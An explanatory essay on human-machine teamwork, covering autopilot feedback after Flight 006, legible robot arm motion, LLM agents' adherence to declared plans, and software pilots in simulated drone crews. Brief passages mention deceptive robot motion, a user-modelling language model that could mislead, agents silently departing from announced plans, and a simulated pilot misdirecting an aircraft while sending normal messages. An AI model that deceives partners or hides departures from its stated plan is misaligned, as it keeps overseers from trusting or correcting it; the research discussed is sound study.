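Accidents like Flight 006 led some people to argue that cockpits had become too automated. The NTSB's report gave them some support by citing research showing that people are poor monitors of machines that do nearly all the work. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman disagreed. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he used Flight 006 to argue that the fault lay in inappropriate feedback and interaction.

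Norman imagines two captains, one who hands control to an autopilot and one who hands it to a first officer flying by hand. For both captains the flying is now automatic, since they are no longer doing it themselves. But a first officer who had to hold the wheel further and further to the left would probably say so, and the pilots would start looking for the reason while they still had plenty of control left. The autopilot makes the same correction without alerting the crew. They then have to take over when it can no longer compensate, which is when the aircraft is hardest to fly and they know least about its condition.

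Norman thinks this kind of automation has an awkward middle level of ability. It can take over the flying, but it can't deal with every abnormal situation or give people the information they would need. In *Essays & Articles*, on his website, he says that designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent, and that it should give continual feedback. A less capable autopilot would return control sooner, and a more capable one could describe the problem it was having. Norman later complained that automated cars also stop driving themselves without warning when driving gets hard, and that drivers may have only a second to respond.

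An earlier flight of the Sriwijaya aircraft supports Norman's comparison. In March 2020 the same captain was monitoring while a first officer flew on autopilot. The first officer noticed that the aircraft would not turn right, told the captain, and disconnected the autopilot. The captain soon found that the left thrust lever was at idle, and they evened out the thrust. The first officer spoke up, as Norman expects a human partner to do, although he was reporting the autopilot's failure rather than an effort of his own.

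But people do not always mention their effort. The first officer in the simulated fuel leak was compensating without saying so, as an autopilot would, and he told his captain that he was having no trouble. Norman's imagined first officer speaks up because he realizes that the captain doesn't know about his effort, but a real first officer may not realize this.

Flight 006 best supports Norman's argument in the period before the wings came level, when the instruments the captain relied on showed almost nothing wrong. The support is weaker for the next 52 seconds, when a display was showing the roll but the captain was looking at the one next to it. More feedback of the same kind might not have helped. In Woods and Sarter's terms, the roll was available but not observable, at least to a captain so absorbed in something else.

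The NTSB's remedy and Norman's are similar in that both would give the pilot feedback. If the captain had been flying by hand, he would have felt in his arms how far he was turning the wheel. The NTSB would have had him switch off the autopilot to get that feedback, while Norman wanted designers to supply it with the autopilot on.

### When should the machine signal trouble?

The Basic Compact requires a partner to give notice before dropping out. Notice that comes with the failure is of little use, as the Comair crew found when their autopilot disconnected. To give notice earlier, a machine has to detect trouble while it is still compensating for it. This is difficult because an autopilot also corrects constantly for turbulence, ordinary turns and slight fuel imbalances.

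The simplest solution is an alarm that sounds when the autopilot's effort passes a fixed threshold. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an autopilot can turn the wheel at most 22°. One flight in 1,000 has a fault that begins when the wheel is at 2° and forces the autopilot to turn it another degree every five seconds, so the autopilot reaches its limit after 100 seconds. In ordinary flying, the wheel passes 8° three times per flight but 18° only once in 50 flights.

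| | Alarm at 8° | Alarm at 18° |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds after | 30 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Warning before the autopilot reaches its limit | 70 seconds | 20 seconds |
| False alarms in 1,000 flights | 3,000 | 20 |
| Real alarms in 1,000 flights | 1 | 1 |

If a crew needs 40 seconds to find the cause and correct it, the alarm at 18° comes too late. The alarm at 8° comes in time, but the crew will probably ignore it or switch it off after hundreds of false alarms. A threshold of 14° would give exactly 40 seconds for this fault, but any fixed threshold gives less warning when a fault develops faster. If the next fault developed twice as fast, the alarm at 14° would give only 20 seconds, and even the alarm at 8° would give only 35.

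Designers can improve on this by having the alarm sound only after the wheel has been past 8° for 15 seconds, so that most gusts don't set it off. The crew still gets 55 seconds of warning. But even if the delay removes nine in ten false alarms, there are still 300 for every real one.

Another way to reduce false alarms is to require several signs at once. The monitor on the Sriwijaya aircraft required both a certain spoiler position and a difference in thrust between the engines. An autopilot may need to turn the control wheel far for many reasons, but few of them also involve one engine producing far more thrust than the other. However, one wrong reading can then keep the monitor from acting, as probably happened over the Java Sea.

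On Flight 006, even a crude alarm on the wheel would probably have sounded early enough. The wheel had passed 18° by about 10:13:10, which was 33 seconds before the autopilot reached its limit and 100 seconds before the captain disconnected it. But over thousands of uneventful flights, the same alarm might also have sounded when nothing was wrong.

After the Comair accident, the NTSB recommended a different alarm, one that sounds when an aircraft banks or pitches further than its autopilot can command. This alarm would rarely sound without good reason, but it responds to the aircraft's bank and pitch rather than to how much the autopilot is correcting, so it gives no warning while those corrections are still working. On Flight 006, a warning at 30° of bank would have come less than 17 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The Sriwijaya crew did get a bank warning, and the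 captain's first response made the bank worse.

David Woods calls this pattern decompensation, a term he borrowed from medicine. A patient who is losing blood can keep a nearly normal blood pressure for a while because the heart beats faster and the blood vessels tighten. When these responses reach their limit, the pressure collapses. Doctors therefore watch the heart rate, which shows how hard the body is compensating, as well as the pressure. A continuous display of the autopilot's effort would let pilots do the same without anyone having to choose a threshold. But pilots would have to notice the display, and the captain of Flight 006 had no attention to spare for another dial.

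### Signals through touch

Nadine Sarter and her colleagues have tried to get around this problem by using touch, which pilots use less than sight. In an experiment Aaron Sklar and Sarter published in 1999, pilots in a simulator had to notice when the automation changed mode without a command from them. One group had only visual indications, another felt a vibration on the wrist, and a third had both. The two groups with vibration noticed more changes and responded faster. The vibration did not interfere with their other visual tasks and worked just as well when those tasks kept them busy.

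A buzz on the wrist helps with the attention half of the problem, because a captain who is staring at the airspeed indicator can still feel it. It doesn't settle when the machine should signal the captain, because the machine's effort grows gradually, with no definite event like a mode change to trigger the signal.

Thomas Ferris and Sarter addressed that question more directly in 2011 with anesthesiologists, who have to monitor a patient while doing other work. In a simulated operation, they compared the usual visual and auditory signals with three kinds of vibration: an alarm and two that continuously conveyed the patient's condition. All three improved performance on several measures. A continuous signal could show a pilot how much an autopilot was compensating and let the pilot judge when it mattered. These experiments did not show that this would work in an aircraft with a failing engine.

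Both experiments used simulators and people who had just learned what the vibrations meant. A pilot who has felt the same signal for years without consequence may stop noticing it, as people do with repeated false alarms. Sarter's group also found that people can miss a change in a vibration's strength if a brief disturbance coincides with it. This seriously limits the use of vibration to show a gradual rise in the autopilot's effort during turbulence.

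Many aircraft already let pilots feel the autopilot compensating. On the 747, the 737 and the Embraer, the control wheel moves when the autopilot corrects the roll, so a pilot with a hand resting on it can feel the correction grow. The sidesticks on an Airbus A320 do not move with the autopilot, so its pilots lack this cue.

Airliners also have a much stronger signal that pilots can feel, the stick shaker, which rattles the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. The recorder on Flight 006 recorded speeds below 100 knots during the dive, far below the roughly 155 knots at which the aircraft would normally stall, yet the crew said they never felt the shaker. The NTSB could not explain why it had not gone off or, if it had, why nobody noticed.

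## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects

Unlike warning devices such as the stick shaker, which exist only to send signals, a robot arm can signal through the movements that do its work, because anyone nearby can see where it is heading. In 2013, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University worked out how an arm should move to make its goal clear. They imagined a robot and a person clearing a table side by side, with two objects left close together. The robot reaches for one, and the person has to tell which it is before taking the other.

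*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two qualities that roboticists had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently.

These two inferences run in opposite directions. Someone who sees a friend pour coffee beans into a grinder infers that the friend wants coffee, and someone who knows that the friend wants coffee expects them to use the grinder. Handwriting can have one of the two qualities without the other. People write more carefully when someone else has to read it, but a friend who opened their diary would expect the usual scrawl.

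An observer who knows which object on the table the robot is reaching for expects its hand to go straight there. But straight paths to two neighbouring objects start out almost the same, so an observer who doesn't know the goal can learn little from the start of the expected motion. If the hand swings out to the right, the motion is less expected, but the observer soon knows that the robot is reaching for the object on the right.

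### The mathematics of a reach

The theory assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient. Let ξ be the path of the hand and *C*[ξ] its cost, such as its length. An observer who knows that the goal is *G* expects a path with probability

P(ξ | *G*) ∝ exp(−*C*[ξ])

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Each extra unit of cost makes a path about 2.7 times less likely, and exp(−*C*[ξ]) also serves as the path's predictability score.

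An observer who doesn't know the goal has to reason backwards from the part of the path they have seen, which Bayes' rule allows. The probability of a goal given the evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand, multiplied by the probability of seeing that evidence if it were the goal. With an approximation that avoids adding up every possible path, this gives

P(*G* | ξ*Q*) = (1/*Z*) × P(*G*) × exp(−*C*[ξ*Q*] − *V*(*Q*, *G*)) / exp(−*V*(*S*, *G*))

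- *S* is where the hand started, *Q* is where it is now, and ξ*Q* is its path from *S* to *Q*.
- P(*G*) is how likely the observer thought *G* was before the hand moved.
- *V*(*Q*, *G*) is the lowest possible cost of getting from *Q* to *G*, and *V*(*S*, *G*) is the lowest from the start.
- *Z* is a number that makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to one.

The formula measures how much of a detour the path so far would be on the way to each object. The object with the smaller detour becomes more probable.

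The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal, *G*\*, over the whole reach:

Legibility[ξ] = ∫ P(*G*\* | ξ up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

The weight *f*(*t*) is larger early in the reach. One choice is *T* − *t*, where *T* is the duration of the reach, so evidence counts for less as the hand gets closer and the goal becomes obvious anyway.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two bottles stand 40 centimetres in front of the hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 to the right. The hand is going for the bottle on the right and moves forward 10 centimetres a second. Every 5 centimetres of path has a cost of one unit, and the observer starts with no idea which bottle the hand is going for. The hand can take a direct path or one that curves out to 14 centimetres on the right before coming back.

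| Time | Direct path: distance left to right and left bottles | Probability of right bottle | Curved path: distance left to right and left bottles | Probability of right bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30.9 and 32.5 cm | 58% | 30.1 and 35.0 cm | 73% |
| 2 seconds | 20.6 and 25.0 cm | 71% | 20.4 and 31.2 cm | 90% |
| 3 seconds | 10.3 and 20.2 cm | 88% | 10.8 and 26.0 cm | 95% |

Both bottles were equally far away at the start, so only the difference in remaining distance matters. After the arm has moved along the direct path for one second, the left bottle is 1.6 centimetres farther away than the right one, a difference of 0.32 units of cost. The odds in favour of the right bottle are therefore exp(0.32) to 1, or about 1.37 to 1, a probability of 58 percent.

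Weighting the three moments by 3, 2 and 1 gives a legibility score of 0.67 for the direct path and 0.82 for the curved one. With the curved path, a person who acts once they are 70 percent sure could start after one second instead of two. But the curved path is 4 centimetres longer, so an observer who knew the goal would consider it only 45 percent as likely as the direct one.

Common ground enters through the term P(*G*). If the partners have agreed that the robot will take the bottle on the right, the person is already sure and a direct reach is fine. If the person wrongly starts out 90 percent sure that it will take the left one, after three seconds they are 44 percent sure of the right bottle with a direct reach and 70 percent sure with the curved path. An exaggerated movement can therefore correct a mistaken belief about the plan even if neither partner is aware of it.

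### What viewers saw in the videos

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describe the 2013 experiments in full. They recruited 432 people online to watch videos in which a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person reached towards one of two objects that were close together. The person's head was out of the picture so that their gaze would not reveal the target.

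Some participants learned the goal in advance, drew the path they expected, and then rated from 1 to 7 how well each video matched it. On average, they rated the direct path 0.8 points higher than the exaggerated one. Other participants stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal, and earned more points for being right sooner. They averaged 6.75 points with the exaggerated path and 5.73 with the direct one, while random guessing would have earned 2.5.

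The two qualities did conflict, but both effects were small. The choice of path accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in the answers. The 2013 paper described the experiments as support for its models, while the 2014 article called the results "partial support" because HERB's direct path was no more predictable than its exaggerated one.

To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they thought HERB would reach. All five gave different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would have to come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third imagined it pushing against the other object for support. People know how a human arm moves, but they had no shared idea of what was efficient for HERB, so no single cost *C* could describe their expectations.

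### Too much exaggeration

A robot that maximizes only the legibility score can move strangely. In the example with the bottles, suppose the hand shot 60 centimetres to the right in the first second. The formula would give the bottle on the right a probability of 97 percent, but a person watching might think the robot had broken down.

The formula doesn't capture this because it only compares the two bottles, while a person can also conclude that the robot is reaching for neither. The term for the path so far is the same whichever bottle is the goal, so it cancels out, however odd the path is.

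Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, also published in 2013, therefore limit how far the path may depart from what people expect. The robot looks for the most legible path for which

*C*[ξ] ≤ β

where β is the highest cost allowed. They call the paths within this limit a "trust region", because outside it they don't trust their own model of the observer.

The researchers tested the limit with seven paths of a dot, one direct and six with β doubling from 10 to 320. Participants stopped a slow video when they knew the goal, and the researchers kept the answers of 297 people. Every path with β of 20 or more was clearly more legible than the direct one. The score peaked at a β of 40 and then levelled off, although the researchers had expected it to fall. With the largest β, people tended either to guess at once or to wait until the end, so their scores were of little use for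 judging the middle of the movement.

In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a path. They were more confident and more often right with β at 40 than with the direct path or with β at 320. (The printed p-value for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320 is 0.45, which looks like a misprint because the test statistic implies about 0.02.) With β at 320, they were also more inclined to think the dot was going for neither goal.

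The best value varies by scene, and Dragan and Srinivasa list finding it as an unsolved problem. Objects that are closer together call for more exaggeration. If the robot is reaching for the middle of three objects in a row, the direct path is already the most legible, since a swing to either side would suggest the wrong object. Obstacles complicate the choice further, because the most legible path may pass closer to an obstacle than people expect.

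### Making tea with a robot

Unlike people watching a video, the 18 participants in Dragan, Bauman and colleagues' *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015) had their own work to do, filling tea orders beside a real two-armed robot. The robot reached for one of several coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which cup it was and fetch the matching ingredients. Each participant worked with three kinds of robot motion: legible, predictable, and "functional", which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything. The test was the third order in each round, when the cups were far from the robot and close together.

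The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the start of the robot's movement until the participant named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. It was 33 percent shorter with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 participants were faster. When the cups stood well apart, the type of motion made no difference, as the theory predicts.

The whole task did not get significantly faster, though 15 participants finished sooner. Some inferred the right cup early but then looked back at the robot to check, which lost them part of the time they had gained. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the early movement gave them enough evidence to start acting but not to be sure they had the right cup.

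Functional motion did much worse than the other two, but the researchers had deliberately picked the least legible of several functional paths. Some people read intentions into the motion, although a planning program had generated the path partly at random. One said the robot "tricked me", and another said it seemed to have a mind of its own.

The participants' ratings conflict with the theory. They tended to rate the legible motion as more predictable too, and some called the direct reach "inefficient". In an online follow-up, 16 people only had to say which motion they expected, and they chose the direct one about 70 percent of the time. When a movement makes people's job easier, they seem to come to believe they expected it all along. Surveys that ask people whether a machine is predictable may therefore partly measure whether it was helpful.

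A robot that takes a longer path so that its partner can start sooner follows the principle of least collaborative effort. Of the 18 participants, 12 preferred this legible motion, but the participants felt no safer with it than with predictable motion. Later studies listed in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) did find gains in perceived safety, comfort and trust.

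The method also assumes that the observer can see everything the arm does. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa dropped this assumption in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* (2016). A swing that is obvious from above may be nearly invisible to someone standing in line with it, so the robot has to account for where its partner stands. According to *Through the Clutter* (2024), a comparison of ten other ways of generating legible motion ranked one by Bodden and colleagues first.

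### Predicting the person, and adapting to them

Klein and colleagues require each partner to predict the other, but the tea robot did not predict the participant. To keep the experiment simple, it took the cups in a fixed order whatever the participant did. A robot could watch a person's hand and use the same formula to infer which object they want. Dragan and Srinivasa first derived the formula's approximation in 2012 for robots that assist a person controlling them remotely.

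A machine that can predict its partner can also adapt to them, but Klein and colleagues warned that adapting could make the machine harder to predict. The warning is plausible, because what a person has learned about a machine goes out of date if the machine keeps changing. However, Klein and colleagues did not support it with an experiment.

The work with HERB is some evidence on the other side, because when five people expect five different movements, a robot that moves the same way for everyone will surprise most of them. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that a predictable robot would have to adapt to each observer, perhaps by learning from that person's demonstrations. They also tried having people get used to the robot's way of moving. In early results, this helped with fairly natural movements but had severe limits with less natural ones. Neither approach fully solves the problem if several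 people share the table, because a robot that has adapted to one of them may be less predictable to the rest.

Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis tested adaptation more directly in a hallway (*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 2026). Participants walked back and forth putting stickers on easels at either end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. In a hallway, the robot's destination is obvious, and a pedestrian mainly needs to know which side it will pass on.

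In the first study, with 45 people, the robot's movement conveyed either its destination or the side on which it would pass. People moved more smoothly when it conveyed the side, and found the robot more competent and less demanding. The advantage was clearest when the robot kept updating its choice of side during the encounter, so adaptation seems to have helped coordination here.

That doesn't refute Klein and colleagues' warning, which applies more to a system that gradually changes its habits over weeks of work with one operator. Two people passing in a hallway need to predict each other for only a few seconds, and the robot's movement showed each adjustment as it happened. Even in a hallway, though, two partners who keep adapting to each other can repeatedly step the same way. Goyal and colleagues cite one method that avoids this by having the robot commit quickly and visibly to a side.

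A second study, also with 45 people, gave pedestrians something to distract them. The theory represents inattention as a number λ that divides the cost, so a distracted person draws weaker conclusions from the same movement. If λ doubled in the example with the bottles, someone who acts once they are 70 percent sure would need to see two seconds of the curved path or three of the direct one. Both times are longer than before, but legible motion would still save a second. In the hallway, legible motion still helped distracted people move smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently improve.

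Machines that talk can adapt their explanations as well as their actions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a language model keep track of what its user knows and misunderstands, and use this to help the user understand the model. On this view, adapting to people makes a machine easier to predict. Kim and colleagues support the proposal with hypothetical examples but do not test it. They concede that a model's picture of its user may change its behaviour in subtle and unwanted ways.

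An agent can explain the same plan differently to a novice and an expert and still be equally predictable to both. It will be harder to predict if it changes what it does depending on who it thinks the user is, especially if the user doesn't know what it has assumed about them.

Kim and colleagues do not recommend their approach for high-stakes uses where the model might be deceptive. A partner that can work out what people will infer can also mislead them. The mathematics that helps a robot arm show which object it is reaching for can also be used to mislead, and Dragan and Srinivasa mention deceptive motion as one possible application.

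### Does an AI agent do what its plan says?

A robot arm has to reveal its goal by moving, but an agent built on a language model can state it. Many such agents write out a plan before they begin. If an agent keeps to its plan, the user knows from the start what it is trying to do and how.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how far three openly available models, Qwen3.6-35B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-26B, follow their own plans. The tasks involved browsing websites, fixing software and moving around a simulated household. Each agent declared a plan and then worked in a common loop called ReAct, in which a model reasons about the latest result, takes one action and repeats. The agent had access to its plan but was not forced to follow it. A program then checked whether the agent had carried out the declared steps in order, allowing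 for extra actions in between.

Agents followed their plans in 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and the set of tasks. On three of the four sets, the rate never exceeded 45 percent. Agents followed longer plans less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed 73 percent of its shortest plans but only 6 percent of those with more than ten steps. Some decline is unsurprising, since a long plan has more steps to miss, but users are also most likely to want a plan when the job is long.

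These figures concern predictability more than legibility. An agent that says it will search a shop's website, compare three kettles and buy the cheapest may do these steps in another order or skip the comparison. The user would still have learned from the plan that the agent meant to buy a kettle. But a plan from one of these agents was usually wrong about the individual steps. None of the three models is among the most capable now available, so stronger ones may do better.

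Departing from a plan can also be right. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compares agents' plans and actions with an exact description of their world. Most failed attempts ended when the agent tried something that was impossible at that point, such as opening a locked door. The agents changed things far more often than they inspected them. An agent that inspected things first would sometimes find that its next step could not work and that it needed a new plan.

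Oota and colleagues also tried to make agents follow their plans more faithfully, using software that imposed the structure of whichever kind of plan the model had chosen. Success rose from 48 to 92 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on software repairs. This suggests that many of the original departures from the plan were not improvements. But the kind of plan that did best on the household tasks lets the agent try several approaches and pick the most promising, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

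An agent that followed its original plan exactly would be easy to predict but unable to respond to what it finds. The Basic Compact lets a partner change course as long as it tells the others. Oota and colleagues' check compares only the declared steps with the actions, so it does not distinguish an agent that announced a better plan halfway through from one that departed from its plan without saying so. The difference matters a great deal to the person who approved the plan, because after an announcement they know they can no longer rely on the old one.

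## A software pilot in a three-member drone crew

An agent that announces a change of plan gives its partners information they need before they ask for it. Team researchers call this pushing information, and they call asking for it pulling. Pushing matters because people can't ask for something they don't know exists, as with Dave's missing handouts. In the 2010s, Nancy Cooke and colleagues at Arizona State University, working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, studied pushing and pulling in crews that flew a simulated drone. In some crews, the pilot was a software agent.

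### One photograph, message by message

*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a three-member crew that has 40 minutes to photograph as many ground targets as it can. The navigator plans the route and knows the speed and altitude limits at each point. The pilot flies the aircraft. The photographer runs the camera and knows what a good picture of each target requires. They communicate only by typed message. Everyone's screen shows the aircraft's current speed and altitude, but not what the pilot means to do next.

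Suppose the next target is called H-area. In a well-coordinated crew, the messages go roughly like this:

1. Well before the aircraft arrives, the navigator tells the pilot that H-area is next, that it is a target, that the speed must stay between 50 and 200 knots, that there is no altitude limit, and that the camera works within 5 nautical miles.
2. The photographer tells the pilot that the picture needs an altitude above 3,000 feet.
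3. The pilot answers that the aircraft will climb to 3,100 feet, or objects if the photographer's needs conflict with the navigator's limits.
4. The photographer takes the picture and tells both partners that it is good. The pilot turns towards the next target, which the navigator has already named.

Cooke and colleagues call this sequence information, negotiation and feedback. Its timing matters as much as its content. Bibyk, Blaha and Myers (2021) explain in *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* that the photographer can't get a picture while the aircraft is still changing speed or altitude. If the photographer mentions the 3,000 feet only when H-area is in range, the crew has to wait for the aircraft to climb. Typed messages add to the delay. In an earlier experiment, people opened a message an average of 10.5 seconds after their partner sent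 it.

### Three kinds of pilot

The software pilot ran on ACT-R, a computer model of human memory and thinking that researchers had developed over several decades. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words, and it could read and write messages as well as fly.

Cooke and colleagues compared ten crews that had a software pilot with ten that had a novice human pilot and ten that had an expert. The expert was one of the experimenters, who followed a script for giving and requesting information in good time at each target. The navigators and photographers were always novices. Each crew flew five missions, and in each it started with 1,000 points and lost some for missed targets, warnings and alarms.

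| | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Observers' rating of coordination (1 to 5) | 2.25 | 2.26 | 3.17 |
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Questions about others' status, first and fifth missions | 5.5 and 5.8 | 14.2 and 7.4 | 17.9 and 12.7 |
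| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |

The software crews had a higher total score than the novice crews, but the difference could easily be chance, so *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) describes the two as performing equally well over a whole mission. But the software crews were less efficient at each target, and their scores fell over the five missions while the expert crews' scores rose. In four missions the software stopped responding to its partners, and the researchers replaced the scores for those missions with statistical estimates.

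Cooke (2019), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, sums up the agent's weakness as a "failure to anticipate", meaning that it could do its own job but did not foresee what the others would need. However, the agent flew well only when its partners sent what it needed in a form it could use. In 120 trial runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 as a pilot, well above the human novices, but with human partners it scored 608, well below them.

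Cooke also reproduces about ten minutes of one crew's messages. The software pilot sent three messages, all questions, and didn't acknowledge any it received. The photographer reported a good photo and told the pilot to go on, then had to repeat this 42 seconds later. The navigator took more than two minutes to answer a question about the next target, and later sent the same answer again. The Basic Compact calls for acknowledgements, and a reply from the pilot such as "OK, going to the next target" might have made the photographer's second message unnecessary.

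### Did the human partners change too?

The human partners seemed to respond by offering less themselves, according to *Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019), a thesis that draws on the same research programme. Lematta compares this with an experiment by Erin Chiou and John Lee, in which people shared fewer resources with a computer agent that shared few with them.

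The counts of status updates don't establish this, because they cover the whole crew. If each member of a novice crew gave a third of its 19.3 updates, any two members gave about 12.9. The crews with a software pilot gave 14.9 in total. That total could be lower than the novice crews' just because the pilot gave few updates, even if both people gave as many as usual.

The software crews gave more than twice as many status updates as they asked questions about status, and they asked fewer such questions than the novice crews did. These figures fit poorly with Cooke and colleagues' description of the software crews as pulling information (asking for it) more than they pushed it (volunteered it). Mostly, they exchanged less information. By the fifth mission, novice crews were asking about half as many questions as at the start, which suggests that partners were learning to supply the answers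 unasked. The software crews showed no such drop, but they asked so few questions at the start that there was little room for one.

### Language or anticipation?

The agent's limited English might explain some of these results. It could not understand references that depended on earlier messages. The researchers therefore told participants in all three groups to put everything about a target into one message and to avoid cryptic abbreviations.

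Bibyk and colleagues found that navigators took this advice further than they needed to. About 90 percent of their messages covered every limit, even when a target had none, and nearly all the navigators listed the limits in the order from the example they were given. In crews that talked over headsets without such advice, only 40 to 50 percent of messages were this complete, and crews settled on different orders.

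The advice may have held back the human crews. In an earlier experiment, ten novice crews who typed without it improved over four missions, while the novice crews who received it did not. Bibyk and colleagues suspect that it kept crews from developing their own routines, like those the students with the tangrams developed. If so, the software pilot matched human crews working under a restriction designed to help it. But these were separate experiments with ten crews each, so something else may have caused the difference.

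The expert crews worked under the same restriction, so it can't explain why they did so much better. Observers rated the novice crews no higher than the software crews, so good English doesn't guarantee good coordination. Much of the expert's advantage came from asking plain questions at the right moment. Software with this agent's English could probably have asked them, though it might not have understood every answer.

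Timing therefore seems to explain the expert crews' lead better than language does, though language may explain more of the software's poor score as a pilot. A fourth group, with software that kept to the expert's schedule but had the same limited English, would have separated the effects of timing and language.

Knowing that the pilot was a machine probably wasn't the main problem. In another experiment, Cooke and colleagues gave 20 crews a human pilot but told half of them that the pilot was software. The two groups' scores were almost identical, at 256 and 259. Afterwards, 90 percent of those told it was software said they had at some point suspected the pilot was a person, but the question was leading.

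### When displays fail, and when the pilot fails

The first comparison took place in fairly normal conditions. In a later study with 22 crews, an experimenter imitated the software pilot so that it could fail at planned times. Over ten missions, displays went blank and the pilot misunderstood its partners. In the last mission, a simulated attacker took the aircraft into the wrong area while the pilot kept sending suitable messages.

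Crews overcame 65 percent of the display failures and 64 percent of the pilot's failures, but only 41 percent of crews overcame the attack. With practice, crews got better at dealing with the displays but worse at dealing with the pilot, and they came to trust the pilot less. The attack was particularly hard because the messages gave no sign of trouble, so a crew had to compare them with where the aircraft was actually going.

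In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues provide better evidence that people change how they treat such a partner, because they looked at pairs within the crew separately. As crews dealt with failures over two sessions, the two people offered each other more information unprompted, but such offers declined between the people and the AI pilot. Trust moved in the same directions. The decline in offers could begin a damaging cycle, since a pilot that already misses things will miss more if its partners stop volunteering information. It could also be a sensible response to a partner that makes poor use of what it is told.

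The expert crews suggest training a single member to ask at the right time as one remedy. Cooke describes how Sandra Hinski applied this to hospital resuscitation teams, whose leaders studied a short communication script for five to ten minutes. Gary took Dave's silence as confirmation, whereas leaders following the script ask for the patient's history if the nurse does not give it immediately.

### Measuring coordination

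Observers' ratings are a weak measure of coordination. Two observers in the main experiment agreed only fairly well when they rated it from 1 to 5, though they agreed much better when they counted types of message. Cooke and colleagues also calculate a score from the times of three events at each target:

κ = (*F* − *I*) / (*F* − *N*)

Here *I* is when the navigator gives the information, *N* is when the pilot and photographer negotiate, and *F* is when the photographer reports a good picture. If these happen at 0, 60 and 180 seconds, κ is 180/120, or 1.5. If the negotiation happens at 150 seconds instead, κ rises to 6. If the negotiation is at 60 seconds but the navigator doesn't give the information until 90, κ is 0.75. Any value below 1 means that these two steps happened in the wrong order. A higher score isn't necessarily better, so researchers mainly look at how it varies from target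 to target.

By this measure, crews with the software pilot coordinated more stably than the others, and the timing of their messages was highly predictable. But they were the least efficient at each target. Cooke reports that crews performed best at a moderate level of stability, a "sweet spot". In the study with failures, Lematta found that the best crews sent more messages with new content or a new pairing of sender and receiver than middling crews did. Partners need to be predictable to each other, but a crew that always coordinates the same way may not be responding to events.

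People can instead fill in a questionnaire about what a partner was like to work with. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, which is based on joint activity theory. People rate 14 statements from 1 to 6, including one that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". The researchers tested the scale in three studies with 409 people in total.

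In one study, 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards and rely on a few permitted hints. They rated human partners 4.1 on average, a program with rules drawn from human play 3.7, and a program that had learned by playing with the first one 2.4. Participants found out whether each partner was human after playing but before rating it, so their opinions of machines may have affected the gap between people and the first program. Those opinions can't easily explain the much larger gap between the two programs. Ratings were also closely correlated with how competent the partner seemed, so the scale may partly measure skill at the game.

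People's reports about their team can differ from how well it works together. The crews who believed their human pilot was software rated that pilot a better team member than the other crews rated theirs, though these crews scored no better. *Who/What Is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) found that in a simulated emergency, mixed teams of people and AI outperformed all-human teams but rated their shared understanding 58 percent lower. A questionnaire is therefore most useful alongside a record of who told whom what, and when.

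Attig and colleagues also used their scale with 182 people who checked articles for errors with a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. The person and the chatbot took turns on one text, so the study didn't test whether a language model would volunteer a fact to a partner who was busy with a different job. Current models could easily read the abbreviations that the software pilot couldn't, but GPT-4.1 wasn't a good partner in the puzzle task despite its fluent English. Researchers could test whether newer models anticipate better by having one act as the pilot and counting what it tells the photographer before the photographer asks.

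## A storm warning lost between air traffic controllers

The drone crews kept the same three members for a whole mission, but an airliner passes from one group of air traffic controllers to the next as it crosses the country. Each transfer is a handoff, in which one party gives a task, or responsibility for it, to another. Klein and colleagues retell a 1998 account by Philip Smith, David Woods and others of a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami that got into trouble after a handoff.

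An airline dispatcher had planned the route and was responsible for warning the captain of dangerous weather along it. During the flight, the dispatcher noticed a line of thunderstorms and proposed a route around it. The captain agreed, and the control centre then handling the flight approved the change. The next centre rejected it and put the aircraft back on its original route.

| Event | Dispatcher | Captain | Receiving centre |
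|---|---|---|---|
| The dispatcher proposes a new route | Knows the route and the reason for it | Learns both and agrees | Not yet involved |
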